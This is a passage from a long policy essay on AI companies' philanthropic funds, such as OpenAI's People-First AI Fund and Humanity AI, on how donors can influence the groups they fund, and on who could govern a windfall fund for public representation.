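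The commission also wanted communities to influence grantmaking. It proposed regional hubs of local foundations and grassroots networks that would help set grant priorities. It also asked for public records of who received money, clear criteria for choosing recipients, formal ways to object, and term limits for grantmaking staff. Participants at a session in Southern California had gone further, asking for communities to "meaningfully govern" how the nonprofit distributed its resources.

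The commission's proposals on independence were more cautious. The commission said that directors of the nonprofit should put the public mission first and follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, and that the for-profit company should not interfere. But it did not ask for community organizations to choose any of the directors, or for the two boards to have different members, so a director could follow all of its principles and still sit on both boards.

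The members' recommendations were not binding. In a reply published by OpenAI, the board thanked the members and called their work "valuable input" but did not accept any particular recommendation. OpenAI has since acted on some of the recommendations.

| What the commission proposed | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep a nonprofit in control, under the oversight of state attorneys general | The October 2025 restructuring did this |
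| Make fast grants to community organizations | A $50 million fund made its first grants in December 2025 |
| Support local arts and culture | Arts became one of the fund's three priorities in 2026 |
| Pay for organizing and public-interest advocacy | A small number of grants went to such groups |
| Give communities a part in decisions about grants | Commission members helped review the first applications, but the board had the final say |
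| Try an AI dividend in a place where automation had displaced workers | The foundation has expressed interest in testing ways to share AI's gains |

The $50 million fund is the clearest result of the commission's work. OpenAI announced it in July 2025 in response to the recommendations. The commission was not responsible for everything in the right-hand column. OpenAI had already said in May 2025, two months before the report, that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the attorneys general had their own reasons for insisting on oversight.

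### Who received the People-First money

OpenAI at first named community organizing among the areas it hoped to support through its People-First AI Fund, alongside education, economic opportunity and health care, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*. By the time the first grants came out, the themes were AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. The themes changed again for the second round and did not include community organizing.

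| | First open call | Second open call |
|---|---|---|
| Grants announced | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| Total | $40.5 million | $50 million |
| Recipients | 208 | 163 |
| Average grant | About $195,000 | About $307,000 |
| Main themes | AI literacy, community innovation, economic opportunity | Support services, arts and culture, local journalism |
| Yearly budget an applicant needed | $500,000 to $10 million | $500,000 to $10 million, with some exceptions |

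Nearly 3,000 organizations applied in the first round, and about 7 percent received grants. The application had only four short questions. According to OpenAI, Zingale's team reviewed every application with outside grantmaking experts, advisers and members of the commission, and sent a shortlist to the foundation's board for the final decision. The foundation's announcement of the second round describes the recipients and their plans but does not explain who chose them.

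Some first-round grants went to organizations with links to the commission. The Dolores Huerta Foundation received one, as did four organizations that the commission's report had quoted: PICO California, Radio Bilingüe, Hispanas Organized for Political Equality and a statewide association of African American school superintendents. This could be innocent, since groups that had spent time on the commission's hearings would have heard about the fund early and been well prepared to apply. OpenAI did not say which members had reviewed applications, or whether they stepped aside when they knew the applicant. Published rules on this would have protected both the reviewers and the unsuccessful applicants.

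The grants give recipients unusual freedom. They are unrestricted, so a group can spend the money however it likes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Recipients do not have to use OpenAI's products, or any AI at all. They can even use the money for lobbying, within the legal limits for American charities. Under the usual formula, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. A tenants' group of that size could therefore spend an entire typical grant lobbying to change eviction laws, whereas Truth Initiative could never have spent its tobacco money on lobbying.

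But the foundation narrowed the pool of applicants before it gave anyone this freedom. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), the 2026 rules asked for "a genuine interest in exploring how AI can strengthen their work". A warehouse workers' center that mainly wanted to stop employers from using AI to set its members' pace could try to describe this as an interest in AI, but a legal aid office that wanted help with its paperwork would fit far better. The rules also excluded programs housed within universities and think tanks.

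Grants were small relative to each recipient's budget. Kindora (2026), a company that tracks grants for nonprofits, reports that the second round capped them at 10 percent of an applicant's yearly operating budget. In the first round, a youth orchestra in Pittsburgh received $90,000, also a tenth of its budget. Grants this small help recipients stay independent, because an organization that loses a tenth of its income can usually cut back and carry on. Students for a Democratic Society, by contrast, collapsed after losing its main patron.

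The same rules make the fund a poor sponsor for new groups. Applicants must already spend at least $500,000 a year, so the foundation has mostly supported groups that others had already built. A grant may also be as small as $50,000. Most of the 2026 recipients were new to the fund, so few of the 208 from the year before had their grants renewed. A group cannot safely hire a permanent lawyer or organizer with a grant it will probably receive only once.

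#### Services, arts and news

Neither round came with a list of grant amounts, so the exact share that went to organizing or advocacy is unknown. Judging by their names and missions, about 20 of the first 208 recipients do a substantial amount of this work. PICO California organizes congregations, the National Institute for Workers' Rights works on employment law, and the Center for Common Ground mobilizes voters. If they received average grants, these 20 or so got around $4 million in total, a tenth of the round. Most of them do other things too, so the amount spent on organizing and advocacy was probably less.

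The list also includes at least three groups that promote a guaranteed income, so an AI company's foundation was helping people argue for the cash payments that most windfall proposals would provide. Far more recipients were youth clubs, libraries, food banks, dance companies and job-training programs.

The board kept $9.5 million of the original $50 million for grants it chose itself. It gave them to five health organizations and one journalism institute, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). One of the health organizations, Dollar For, helps patients apply for hospital charity care and has eliminated more than $150 million of medical debt. This is excellent work and worth a great deal to the families it helps, but it doesn't change the hospitals' billing rules.

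The second round moved further toward services. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) cites Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which is testing AI for client intake and for help in several languages. Legal aid offices sometimes win cases that change the rules for everyone, but many take federal money that bars them from class actions and most lobbying, even if they also have other funding. JustFix, a New York group, is closer to representation. It wants to use AI to help renters understand their rent records and fight eviction, and is involving tenant organizers in the design.

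Local newsrooms are harder to classify. Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make the Hawaii Legislature's records easier to search, which may help a reporter expose a bad bill before it passes. Olson's latent groups suffer partly because nobody is watching on their behalf. Journalism helps with that, but someone else still has to draft an amendment, find the votes or take the state to court.

### Health, jobs and policy research

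The foundation's larger commitments follow a similar pattern. In August 2026 it started a program called AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy and gave the first $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, an alliance of health organizations. That is as much as both years of the People-First fund combined. The money will help doctors and health departments use AI to find patients who have dropped out of care, beginning with hepatitis C in four states. Makanju writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that a cure has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated.

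The commission's July 2025 report mentions that OpenAI staff were already working on hepatitis C care with a health system. If the foundation's biggest gift to civil society is connected to that work, the idea for it came from inside the company.

A separate commitment of $250 million, for workers and economies disrupted by AI, is more promising for representation. It covers better measurement of AI's economic effects, help for people who lose their jobs, and research on new ways to share the gains. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba write that they want workers to have some say in how their employers use AI, and citizens to have real influence over the institutions that steer the economy. They also want to study windfall mechanisms and public wealth funds, and cite Norway and Alaska as models.

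They set no amount aside for voice and do not name unions or other membership organizations as likely recipients. The money could pay for a works council's technical adviser, or all of it could go to economists and retraining schemes. For now, the public can send in accounts of how AI is affecting their work and lives. The foundation plans to run some of the programs itself, according to NDTV. The foundation said it would announce its first initiatives before the end of 2026.

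Norway's and Alaska's funds are also awkward models for public voice. Norwegians control their fund through strong parties and unions that existed before it, and Alaskans could not protect their dividend without an organization of their own. A study of only the financial design of either fund would miss how the public gets a voice, which is the part the foundation says it wants.

OpenAI itself funds policy research on a much smaller scale than the foundation's grants. In August 2026 it announced grants to 14 projects, totaling $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in free use of its models, after more than 400 people and organizations responded to its call. Each project gets an average of about $71,000 in cash for six months' work. The recipients listed in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include the Tax Foundation, which will study how to tax an economy that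 uses more AI, and the Windfall Trust, which will expand its working groups on economic policy in several countries. OpenAI invited the recipients to challenge its assumptions.

Such research can be useful to the public. For example, a union that wants to propose a tax on AI profits needs an estimate of what it would raise. But think tanks have no members who can vote out their leaders, and nobody on the list has the job of bargaining or campaigning for a particular group. One of the projects, at Yonsei University, will use AI to assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. It might help voters there see which legislators do their work, but that is quite different from helping voters win a political argument.

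### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Other large AI companies also spend mostly on research, training and access to their products. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund would be far bigger than anything the company has done so far, but its purposes are still undecided, except that it can't pay for lobbying or political contributions. In June 2025 Anthropic started an Economic Futures Program, which offered researchers up to $50,000 each and free use of its models to study how AI affects work and productivity. The program pays for research about workers but gives them no formal role.

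Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, announced a $75 million AI Opportunity Fund in April 2024 to train Americans in using AI, largely through nonprofits. An earlier $20 million fund, created in September 2023, supports research on AI and public policy. Most of its first recipients were think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the R Street Institute, but one was the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a large coalition of civil rights groups. So an AI company does sometimes fund an organization that speaks for a constituency, though in this case the money was designated for research.

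Microsoft promised the most, more than $4 billion over five years to schools, colleges and nonprofits through its Microsoft Elevate program, announced in July 2025. The program's main goal is to help 20 million people earn credentials in AI. The $4 billion includes AI and cloud services as well as cash, and those services cost Microsoft less to provide than a customer would pay for them. A school that builds its lessons around free software may later become a paying customer.

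The same month, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to fund a training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big US teachers' unions. Microsoft offered $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (some of it in services) and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. This is the most direct payment any of these programs has made to a large membership organization, but the academy teaches teachers to use AI and does not pay for contract negotiations or lobbying.

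The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit liked this model because the union insisted that teachers help shape the tools as well as receive them. The union could insist because it had about 1.8 million members before any AI company contacted it. Members' dues pay its bargaining staff, and $23 million over several years is small compared with those dues. Translators or call-center workers without a union would have much less to offer in negotiations, and the companies might not invite them at all. Whether the academy will also change how the union talks about AI companies is part of the broader question of how funders influence the groups they fund.

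Microsoft has also shown that a company can help workers organize without giving them a grant. In December 2023 it agreed with the AFL-CIO to share information about new AI technology, listen to workers as it develops products, and respect employees' right to join unions. An employer that stays neutral during a union drive removes one of the main obstacles to forming a union, which its members then fund themselves. The agreement mainly helps Microsoft's own workers, though, and does little for people whose employers buy its software.

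### Humanity AI

The closest thing to a fund for representation is Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative by ten foundations outside the AI industry, including the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and Omidyar Network. Its average of $100 million a year is about a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation promised for its first year of large grants.

In September 2026 Humanity AI opened a $10 million call for projects that build communities' "collective power to shape how AI is built, governed and used". Humanity AI (2026) welcomes efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities", and the fund's director, Beth Goldberg, spoke of a better future "with AI or without it". The warehouse workers' center that had trouble fitting OpenAI's rules would easily fit this call, since labor is one of its three subjects. For projects that involve AI models, the fund prefers open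 ones, which would favor few of OpenAI's or Anthropic's main products.

Some of Humanity AI's first grants went to policy groups. The AI Now Institute, which often criticizes big technology companies, got $500,000 for research and strategies to hold AI to account. The Center for Democracy and Technology got the same amount for work that includes civil rights advocacy, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Each grant is more than one and a half times the average People-First grant and seven times the average cash grant from OpenAI's policy program.

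Other money will pay for public discussion. Data & Society, a research institute, will work with the Digital Public Library of America to bring communities together in libraries across the country, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Judging by Granted AI's breakdown, the $18 million seems to include the $10 million open call, so adding the two figures would probably count the $10 million twice.

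Applications for the open call closed on October 21, 2026, and its results will show whether "collective power" means organizations that can bargain and campaign or mostly workshops and new software. The announcement allows for both. The call is only 2 percent of the $500 million, or $10 million, which could support 20 groups at $500,000 each.

Most of the ten funders are private foundations, which American law bars from earmarking grants for lobbying, although recipients may use general support grants to lobby. The OpenAI Foundation, the richest AI charity, is a public charity and can pay for lobbying directly, within limits. It therefore has more legal freedom than Ford or MacArthur to fund campaigns for new laws, but it has used little of that freedom so far.

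Humanity AI's money is partly tied to the technology industry. Omidyar Network's fortune came from eBay, and Mozilla earns much of its income by making Google the default search engine in its browser. Any foundation with a broad portfolio of American shares also has a lot of money in Microsoft and Alphabet. But none of the founders controls a leading AI developer or keeps nearly all its wealth in one, so a strict new law would cost them much less than it would cost the OpenAI Foundation. Their grantees still have no vote on who runs the fund, and after five years they will have to find another funder or persuade this one to continue.

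## How funders influence the groups they pay

A funder can change what a group does without giving it orders. It can fund only groups that already agree with it, attach conditions to a grant, or leave a group worried about whether the next grant will come. Lawmakers also limit what charities and legal aid offices may do. Each of these could lead to capture, in which an organization's aims shift toward those of its funder.

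### Choosing which groups to pay

Influence through the selection of grantees is hard to detect because nobody has to change their mind. If a company funds ten groups that like it and none that criticize it, the ten can hire more staff and publish more reports while still saying what they believe.

Companies choose charities partly for political reasons. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied 324 foundations of large American companies from 1998 to 2014. They found the foundations' grants in tax filings and used lobbying reports to identify the congressional committees that mattered to each company. When a legislator joined one of those committees, charities in that legislator's district tended to receive more of the company's money. They compared the same company and district over time, so a company's lasting ties to its home town cannot explain the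 result.

Two other tests supported the same conclusion. After a representative left Congress, corporate giving to the district fell and later recovered. A nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as similar nonprofits in the same state.

Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much corporate charitable giving is political by comparing it with contributions from companies' political action committees (PACs), which give to candidates. When a legislator's committees covered 10 percent more of the issues a company lobbied on, PAC contributions rose by about 6.37 percent and charitable gifts in the district by about 0.40 percent. If PAC money is entirely political and a committee seat raises the value of both kinds of giving equally, the political share of charity is 0.40 divided by 6.37, or 6.3 percent. That share of corporate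 giving in 2014 would be about $1.1 billion, roughly a third of that year's federal lobbying spending. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the share doubles to 12.6 percent.

Even at the higher figure, most corporate charity isn't political. The political gifts are meant to please legislators, and the charities that receive them may not change at all. But a group that serves people well can lose money to a weaker one in a district that is more useful to the company.

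### What groups say after a gift

The same economists, with one more co-author, then looked for changes in the groups themselves. Anyone can comment on a rule proposed by an American agency, and the agency has to consider the comments before it makes the rule final. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched grants from corporate foundations to nearly a million comments that organizations submitted between 2003 and 2016.

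In any one year, a given company and a given nonprofit had about a 0.18 percent chance of commenting on the same rule. A gift from the company to the nonprofit in that year or the year before raised the chance by 76 percent. The estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so the pair's long-standing shared interests can't account for it. In the strictest version of the test, commenting on the same rule was not linked to a gift the year after.

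The economists also used software to score how similar the comments' wording was. After a recent gift, the donor's and grantee's comments were more alike by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation, a small effect with a standard error more than half its size. Because people can use the same words to argue opposite things, they also checked the comments' tone with a list of negative words. They found no sign that recent grantees were contradicting their donors, but the gifts did not bring the two sides' tone closer either. The study is therefore better evidence that gifts affect which rules a group comments on than that they change its position.

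Regulators seem to pay attention to these extra comments. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. In those cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about 33 percent more often. An official who doesn't know about the grant may mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support.

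Bertrand and colleagues suggest that companies may be buying comments, or may be funding groups that happen to agree with them about a coming rule. For example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to make housing and credit affordable for poorer families. The next year, the bank and the institute both told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would keep people from buying homes. The institute could easily have believed this without the money, since large down payments do exclude poor buyers. Either way, officials hear more from the groups that agree with companies.

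Other cases are harder to explain innocently. The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments that supported the utility and copied wording from the company's lobbying materials. The state commission cited those comments when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90 percent.

A group that criticizes a donor's business can also lose its funding. After the NAACP's St. Louis branch spoke against coal to the Environmental Protection Agency, Peabody Coal, a regular donor, stopped funding it. According to the NAACP, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends." Philip Morris's funding for the national Young Women's Christian Association ended after the association signed a public letter criticizing tobacco marketing. Other groups that hear such stories may keep quiet without any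 warning from their own donors.

These cases came to light through journalists, lawsuits and activists, so they show what can happen but not how often. The activists have funders too. The Energy and Policy Institute, which published ten case studies of utilities' giving, gets its money from charities that support conservation and climate action, according to the business school Chicago Booth.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

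Scholars disagree about whether a funder chose the NAACP's best-known cause, ending school segregation. Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a foundation used its money to turn the organization away from its campaign against lynching. She calls this "movement capture".

The Garland Fund began in 1922 with about $1 million from Charles Garland, a young heir who objected to inherited wealth. Garland told its directors not to control the groups they paid, whether through conditions or "by any other means". The fund's first grants to the NAACP supported a publicity campaign the organization was already running for a federal law against lynching.

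In May 1929, as money ran low, the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to fund only projects that they or their committees sponsored. A year later they promised the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits against discrimination in schools, railroad cars, juries and housing. The plan did not include racial violence. Walter White of the NAACP had drafted it with Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the fund's board. White sent Ernst a version "along the lines which you suggested" and told him he had "no pride of authorship".

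Francis reads these letters as reluctant compliance. No other donor had given the NAACP $1,000 or more before the fund did, so refusing would have been very costly. In her count of subjects in the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940, racial violence came up more often than labor, education or voting in every year through 1931, and then education rose sharply.

Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, gives the NAACP's leaders more of the credit. One of them, W. E. B. Du Bois, had asked the fund in 1924 for money to study unequal schools. Others argued that better schools would help Black workers organize. NAACP leaders also believed that the anti-lynching advertisements had already reduced lynching, which may have made them more willing to take on something else.

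After the 1929 stock market crash, the fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 grant. The NAACP's lawyers nevertheless kept working on schools until 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. If they had wanted only the grant, they would have had little reason to continue for another twenty years.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The NAACP's leaders had their own reasons to fight for better schools, but the fund seems to have moved that fight ahead of work they considered more urgent. The fund's failure to pay also narrowed the agenda. With only $10,000 to spend, the NAACP's chief lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, set aside segregated transportation to concentrate on schools. *Brown* was a great victory, so a funder's influence can have good results. But an AI fund for organized representation should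 let people choose their own fights, because a worker who most wants protection from layoffs gains little voice if the fund prefers to pay for privacy lawsuits.

### Patrons who paid for confrontation

The Garland Fund is also an example of a patron that did not avoid conflict or make its groups milder. Its first grant supported striking coal miners in Pennsylvania. It later paid for socialist newspapers, labor colleges, and the legal defense of Communists and anarchists. Witt finds that the NAACP's litigation campaign accounted for only 3 percent of the fund's spending over two decades. Many of the strikes it supported failed, and it lost nearly $40,000 in bail when labor organizers fled to the Soviet Union.

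The fund could do this because its directors wanted to change the economic system and, unlike an AI company's foundation, had no company to protect. Even a union, the United Auto Workers, stopped funding Students for a Democratic Society over political differences.

Groups can also influence their funders. James Weldon Johnson led the NAACP and sat on the Garland Fund's board, where he repeatedly argued for Black organizations. An organizer writing in The Forge says that civil rights funders and the movement influenced each other, but also recalls a press conference that seemed to distract a coalition from ideas its members thought would work better.

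Corporate money does not always make a group timid. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group well known for suing the federal government, commented on 816 rules, more than any other nonprofit in *Hall of Mirrors* that had received a corporate foundation grant. Its corporate grants may have been tiny compared with its budget, in which case it had little to lose. A group that gets half its money from one company has much more reason to be careful.

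### Legal limits on advocacy

Public money can come with much stricter conditions than a company's grant. In 1974 Congress created the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that pays local offices to represent poor people in civil cases. In 1996 Congress cut the corporation's budget from $400 million to $278 million and imposed many restrictions. Offices that take the money may not bring class actions, organize political campaigns, or represent prisoners in lawsuits. They also may not lobby, with narrow exceptions, and must turn away many immigrants.

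These restrictions also cover what an office does with private donations. To avoid them, it has to set up a legally, physically and financially separate organization, which is expensive for a small office. The 1996 law let offices continue much of their work for individual clients but ended much of their work on behalf of clients as a group. For example, if a state's software wrongly cut the disability benefits of 5,000 people, a lawyer at one of these offices could represent them one at a time but could not file a class action for all of them.

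In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down one of the restrictions Congress had placed on legal aid offices that take federal money. The restriction barred their lawyers from challenging welfare laws, even when a client's claim to benefits depended on it, and the court held that this distorted the legal process. Most of the other restrictions remain, and they would limit the work an AI fund could pay for at those offices.

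American tax law also bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates and from making lobbying a "substantial" part of what they do. Because "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose a spending formula instead. It allows them to spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity reaches that maximum with a budget of $17 million, so one with a budget of $200 million can't spend more on lobbying. Only a quarter of the allowance can pay for appeals that urge the public to contact legislators.

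Private foundations face a heavy tax if they earmark grants for lobbying. Social welfare organizations, another kind of nonprofit, can lobby for their causes without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them as charity. An AI fund that wanted to support campaigns for new laws would need to be able to pay these organizations.

These tax limits apply to lobbying on legislation. Comments on an agency's proposed rule usually do not count as lobbying, and neither do most lawsuits. A charity funded by a company's foundation can therefore send regulators comments that favor the company without using its lobbying allowance, while a tenants' charity that asks a legislature for a new eviction law must count that spending against its allowance.

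### OpenAI, its critics and newsrooms

In 2025, while defending against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. It asked Encode, an AI policy group that had filed a brief in the case, about its links to Musk and for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had taken no part in the lawsuit.

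Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, who runs a competing AI company and could have used nonprofits to make his case look more popular. *Hall of Mirrors* is about this kind of hidden support. But communications about a state bill have much less to do with who paid for a brief, and answering a subpoena can use up much of a small group's time and money. Refusing OpenAI's grants does not protect a critic from this burden. A group that expects to oppose AI companies needs money for lawyers, much as the American Legacy Foundation needed its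 reserves when Lorillard sued over its advertisements.

Newsrooms face a related problem now that the OpenAI Foundation pays for local journalism. Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, discussed this in an October 2026 essay, *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes a dispute over money from AI critics to the Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. Its director, Cillian Crosson, said the center never directs coverage and keeps its funding separate from what its fellows write. He accused OpenAI of attacking the reporting without answering its findings.

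A firewall like this can stop a donor from changing a story, but it is less useful when an editor worries that a harsh story will lose the newsroom its next grant. Readers should know about the funding whether it comes from OpenAI or its critics, and they still need to judge the reporting by its evidence.

### Safeguards

The four usual safeguards are endowments, long fixed terms, several donors, and renewal decisions made by someone other than the donor. They mainly address a group's fear of losing its funding, and how well they work depends on the details.

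Suppose an advocacy group spends $2 million a year, and criticizing a donor would raise the chance of losing that donor's yearly grant by 40 percentage points. The expected cost of criticism is $400,000 if the donor provides half the budget but $80,000 if it provides a tenth, and a determined group could accept the smaller loss.

But having ten donors helps only if they have different interests. If all ten were AI companies that reacted the same way to a campaign for stricter rules, the expected cost would be $800,000, twice as much as with one donor who paid half. In other industries, companies with similar interests have funded the same group. In a 1994 budget document quoted by Bertrand and colleagues, Mobil's foundation recommended $15,000 for the American Council on Science and Health, and noted that the council's director often answered "public interest" groups in public. The council's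 other donors included Chevron, Shell and Exxon.

An endowment almost entirely removes the fear of non-renewal, but the group would need $50 million at a spending rate of 4 percent. A ten-year grant would cost at most $20 million and would work nearly as well in the early years. The pressure would return toward the end, as the group began thinking about its next grant. Deciding on renewal in the seventh year would help, because a group that didn't win renewal would have three years to find other money.

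Somebody independent of the donor should decide whether to renew a grant. A joint committee is not enough if the donor controls it. The Garland Fund, for example, gave itself three seats and the NAACP two on the committee that oversaw its grant to the NAACP. The fund's early policy of not interfering with grantees was also too easy to drop, since its directors could change it at an ordinary meeting. An AI company that promises not to interfere should put the promise in a contract that its grantees can enforce, and give up the power to replace the people who decide on renewals.

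A disclosure rule would be easy to add. GLAAD, a gay rights organization, endorsed AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile without telling regulators that it had received money from AT&T. When the funding became public, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. If grantees had to name their large donors in every comment and report, officials could take the funding into account from the start.

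None of this corrects a biased initial choice of groups. If an AI company funded only groups that liked its plans, ten-year grants would make those groups more secure, and its critics would still have no funding.

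## Who could decide how the representation money is spent

Ten-year grants and endowments protect whichever groups a fund has already chosen, so whoever chooses the groups has most of the power. That could be a committee of experts, a board with company seats, elected representatives, a panel drawn by lot, or every adult in the country. *The Windfall Clause* discusses some of these options, and people in Austria and Seattle have tried others with real money.

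### What a distributor would need

O'Keefe and colleagues want four things from the distributor, the outside body that would receive windfall money.

- **Effectiveness:** it should do as much good as possible with each dollar.
- **Accountability:** powerful people should be unable to divert the money to narrow ends. Published reasons for decisions, a second signature on every payment and rewards for whistleblowers would all help.
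- **Legitimacy:** because the clause is meant to benefit everyone, everyone should have some voice in it. The public might elect some of the decision-makers, or individuals might get the right to challenge them in court.
- **Firm buy-in:** companies have to be willing to sign. The distributor could celebrate their generosity, or let them influence how it spends the money.

Letting companies influence how the representation money is spent makes them more likely to sign a windfall clause, but it takes away some of the public's voice. The loss is greatest when the money pays for advocacy. For example, a company that could strike ten recipients from a list of a hundred proposed grants could remove every serious critic, and the list would still look almost the same.

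Publicity is a safer inducement, but few companies would advertise that they had paid for a lawsuit against themselves. A better compromise would be to write limits on spending into the contract when the company signs. The clause might rule out money for election candidates or cap the share that goes to lawsuits. The public could read those limits and object to them years before any money arrived, and the company could not use them later against a particular critic.

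### Three sketches

An appendix to the Windfall Clause report outlines three possible distributors, which O'Keefe and colleagues call only sketches. None was designed to fund advocacy, and each would do so badly in a different way.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would consist of experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants only to highly cost-effective projects. Several managers living in different countries would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. They might vote anonymously, which would make them harder to bribe but would stop the public from learning who had rejected a group.

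The demand for proof is a bigger obstacle. A health charity can count the children it has vaccinated, but an advocacy group may lose nine campaigns and win a tenth whose benefits justify all ten, and several other groups may claim credit for that win. Careful experts would probably fund the health charity. The sketch also suggests that grants could require recipients to publicize the company's connection to their work, which would be awkward for a union in a dispute with that company.

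The Windfall Trust would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. Trustees would invest the money or pay it out, and beneficiaries could sue them for neglecting their duties. But the trustees would work for people's financial benefit, so they might doubt that they were allowed to pay for a campaign. Olson's free-rider problem also weakens the right to sue. In the report's example, a company owes $488 billion in 2060, when the world may have about 10 billion people. Each would have about $49 at stake, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

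The trust might also offer to buy the company or its assets, perhaps with the consent of a majority of beneficiaries, so that some of the money goes back to the company's investors. This helps win support but leaves less money for the public.

The AI for Good Fund would consist of "pods" that used AI to pursue goals such as better health and infrastructure. An oversight body would pay for them, and its board might be divided among national governments, development experts, democratically elected representatives and AI companies, which would be included for their technical knowledge. If each group had a quarter of the seats, the companies could not win a vote alone. But governments that owned large stakes in AI companies might often vote with them, and the two groups together would have half the seats.

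Under the sketch, pods would spend their money free of improper influence from the oversight body. But the same body could merge, split or close a pod based on its performance, and that power could pressure a pod representing displaced workers to spend in ways the body favors.

### Outsiders with a right to sue

In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little to gain from doing so. In *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that a nonprofit or its founders sign a contract with independent agents, who could monitor the managers and sue them for breaking the charter. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow these "contract plaintiffs" for the expert fund and suggest they could protect the pods too.

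Manne prefers hired agents to a general right to sue because he expects them to bring fewer frivolous cases. The agents would compete for clients, so one that sued over minor matters would lose business. Some evidence suggests that the threat of a lawsuit improves charities. Where state law lets donors sue, private foundations tend to attract more donations and spend a smaller share of their budgets on administration.

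But competition only helps if the client wants a strict monitor. Managers who hired their own monitor would be tempted to choose a lenient one. A company that founded the fund might choose one that scrutinized only grants to its critics, and Lorillard's four-year lawsuit over the "truth" advertisements showed how costly such attention can be for a group. It would be safer for a court or an association of grantees to appoint the monitors, and for the fund to pay them a fixed fee.

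The agents would also be limited to enforcing what the charter said. If it required "effective" spending, they could sue over any campaign that lost. A charter could instead reserve a fixed share of the money for membership organizations that take nothing from AI companies. A judge can check whether a group has members and who pays it without deciding whether its campaign was wise.

### The present-day Windfall Trust

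A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust exists today, but it is not the trust in the sketch. The existing nonprofit started as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organization. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay everyone a basic income, starting with the most vulnerable people.

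The Windfall Trust now works mainly on policy. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of proposals for dealing with AI's economic effects and says the group wants to help individual countries prepare plans. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the group a "policy accelerator". The trust has no windfall to distribute and is itself a recipient of OpenAI's policy research grants.

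One of its founding researchers, Yelizarova, still argues for a global fund. In *The Missing Institution*, she calls the original Windfall Clause "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She looks at public shareholdings, taxes, and fees for companies that automate much of their workforce. People would receive the money as regular cash payments, and each would have a legal claim to a share, unlike Alaskans, whose dividend depends on the legislature.

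Yelizarova does not set money aside for representation or explain who would elect the fund's managers. But a register of everyone with a claim could serve as an electoral roll or as a mailing list for vouchers.

### Electing the people in charge: Austria's Chamber of Labour

Austria created its Chamber of Labour by law in 1920. Nearly all employees have to belong, and they pay 0.5 percent of their gross wages up to a ceiling. A worker who earns €3,000 a month pays €15. Each of the nine regional chambers has an elected assembly. Every employee's vote helps set the political course for the next five years, according to the Vienna chamber's guide *AK Wahl 2024* (AK Wien, 2023).

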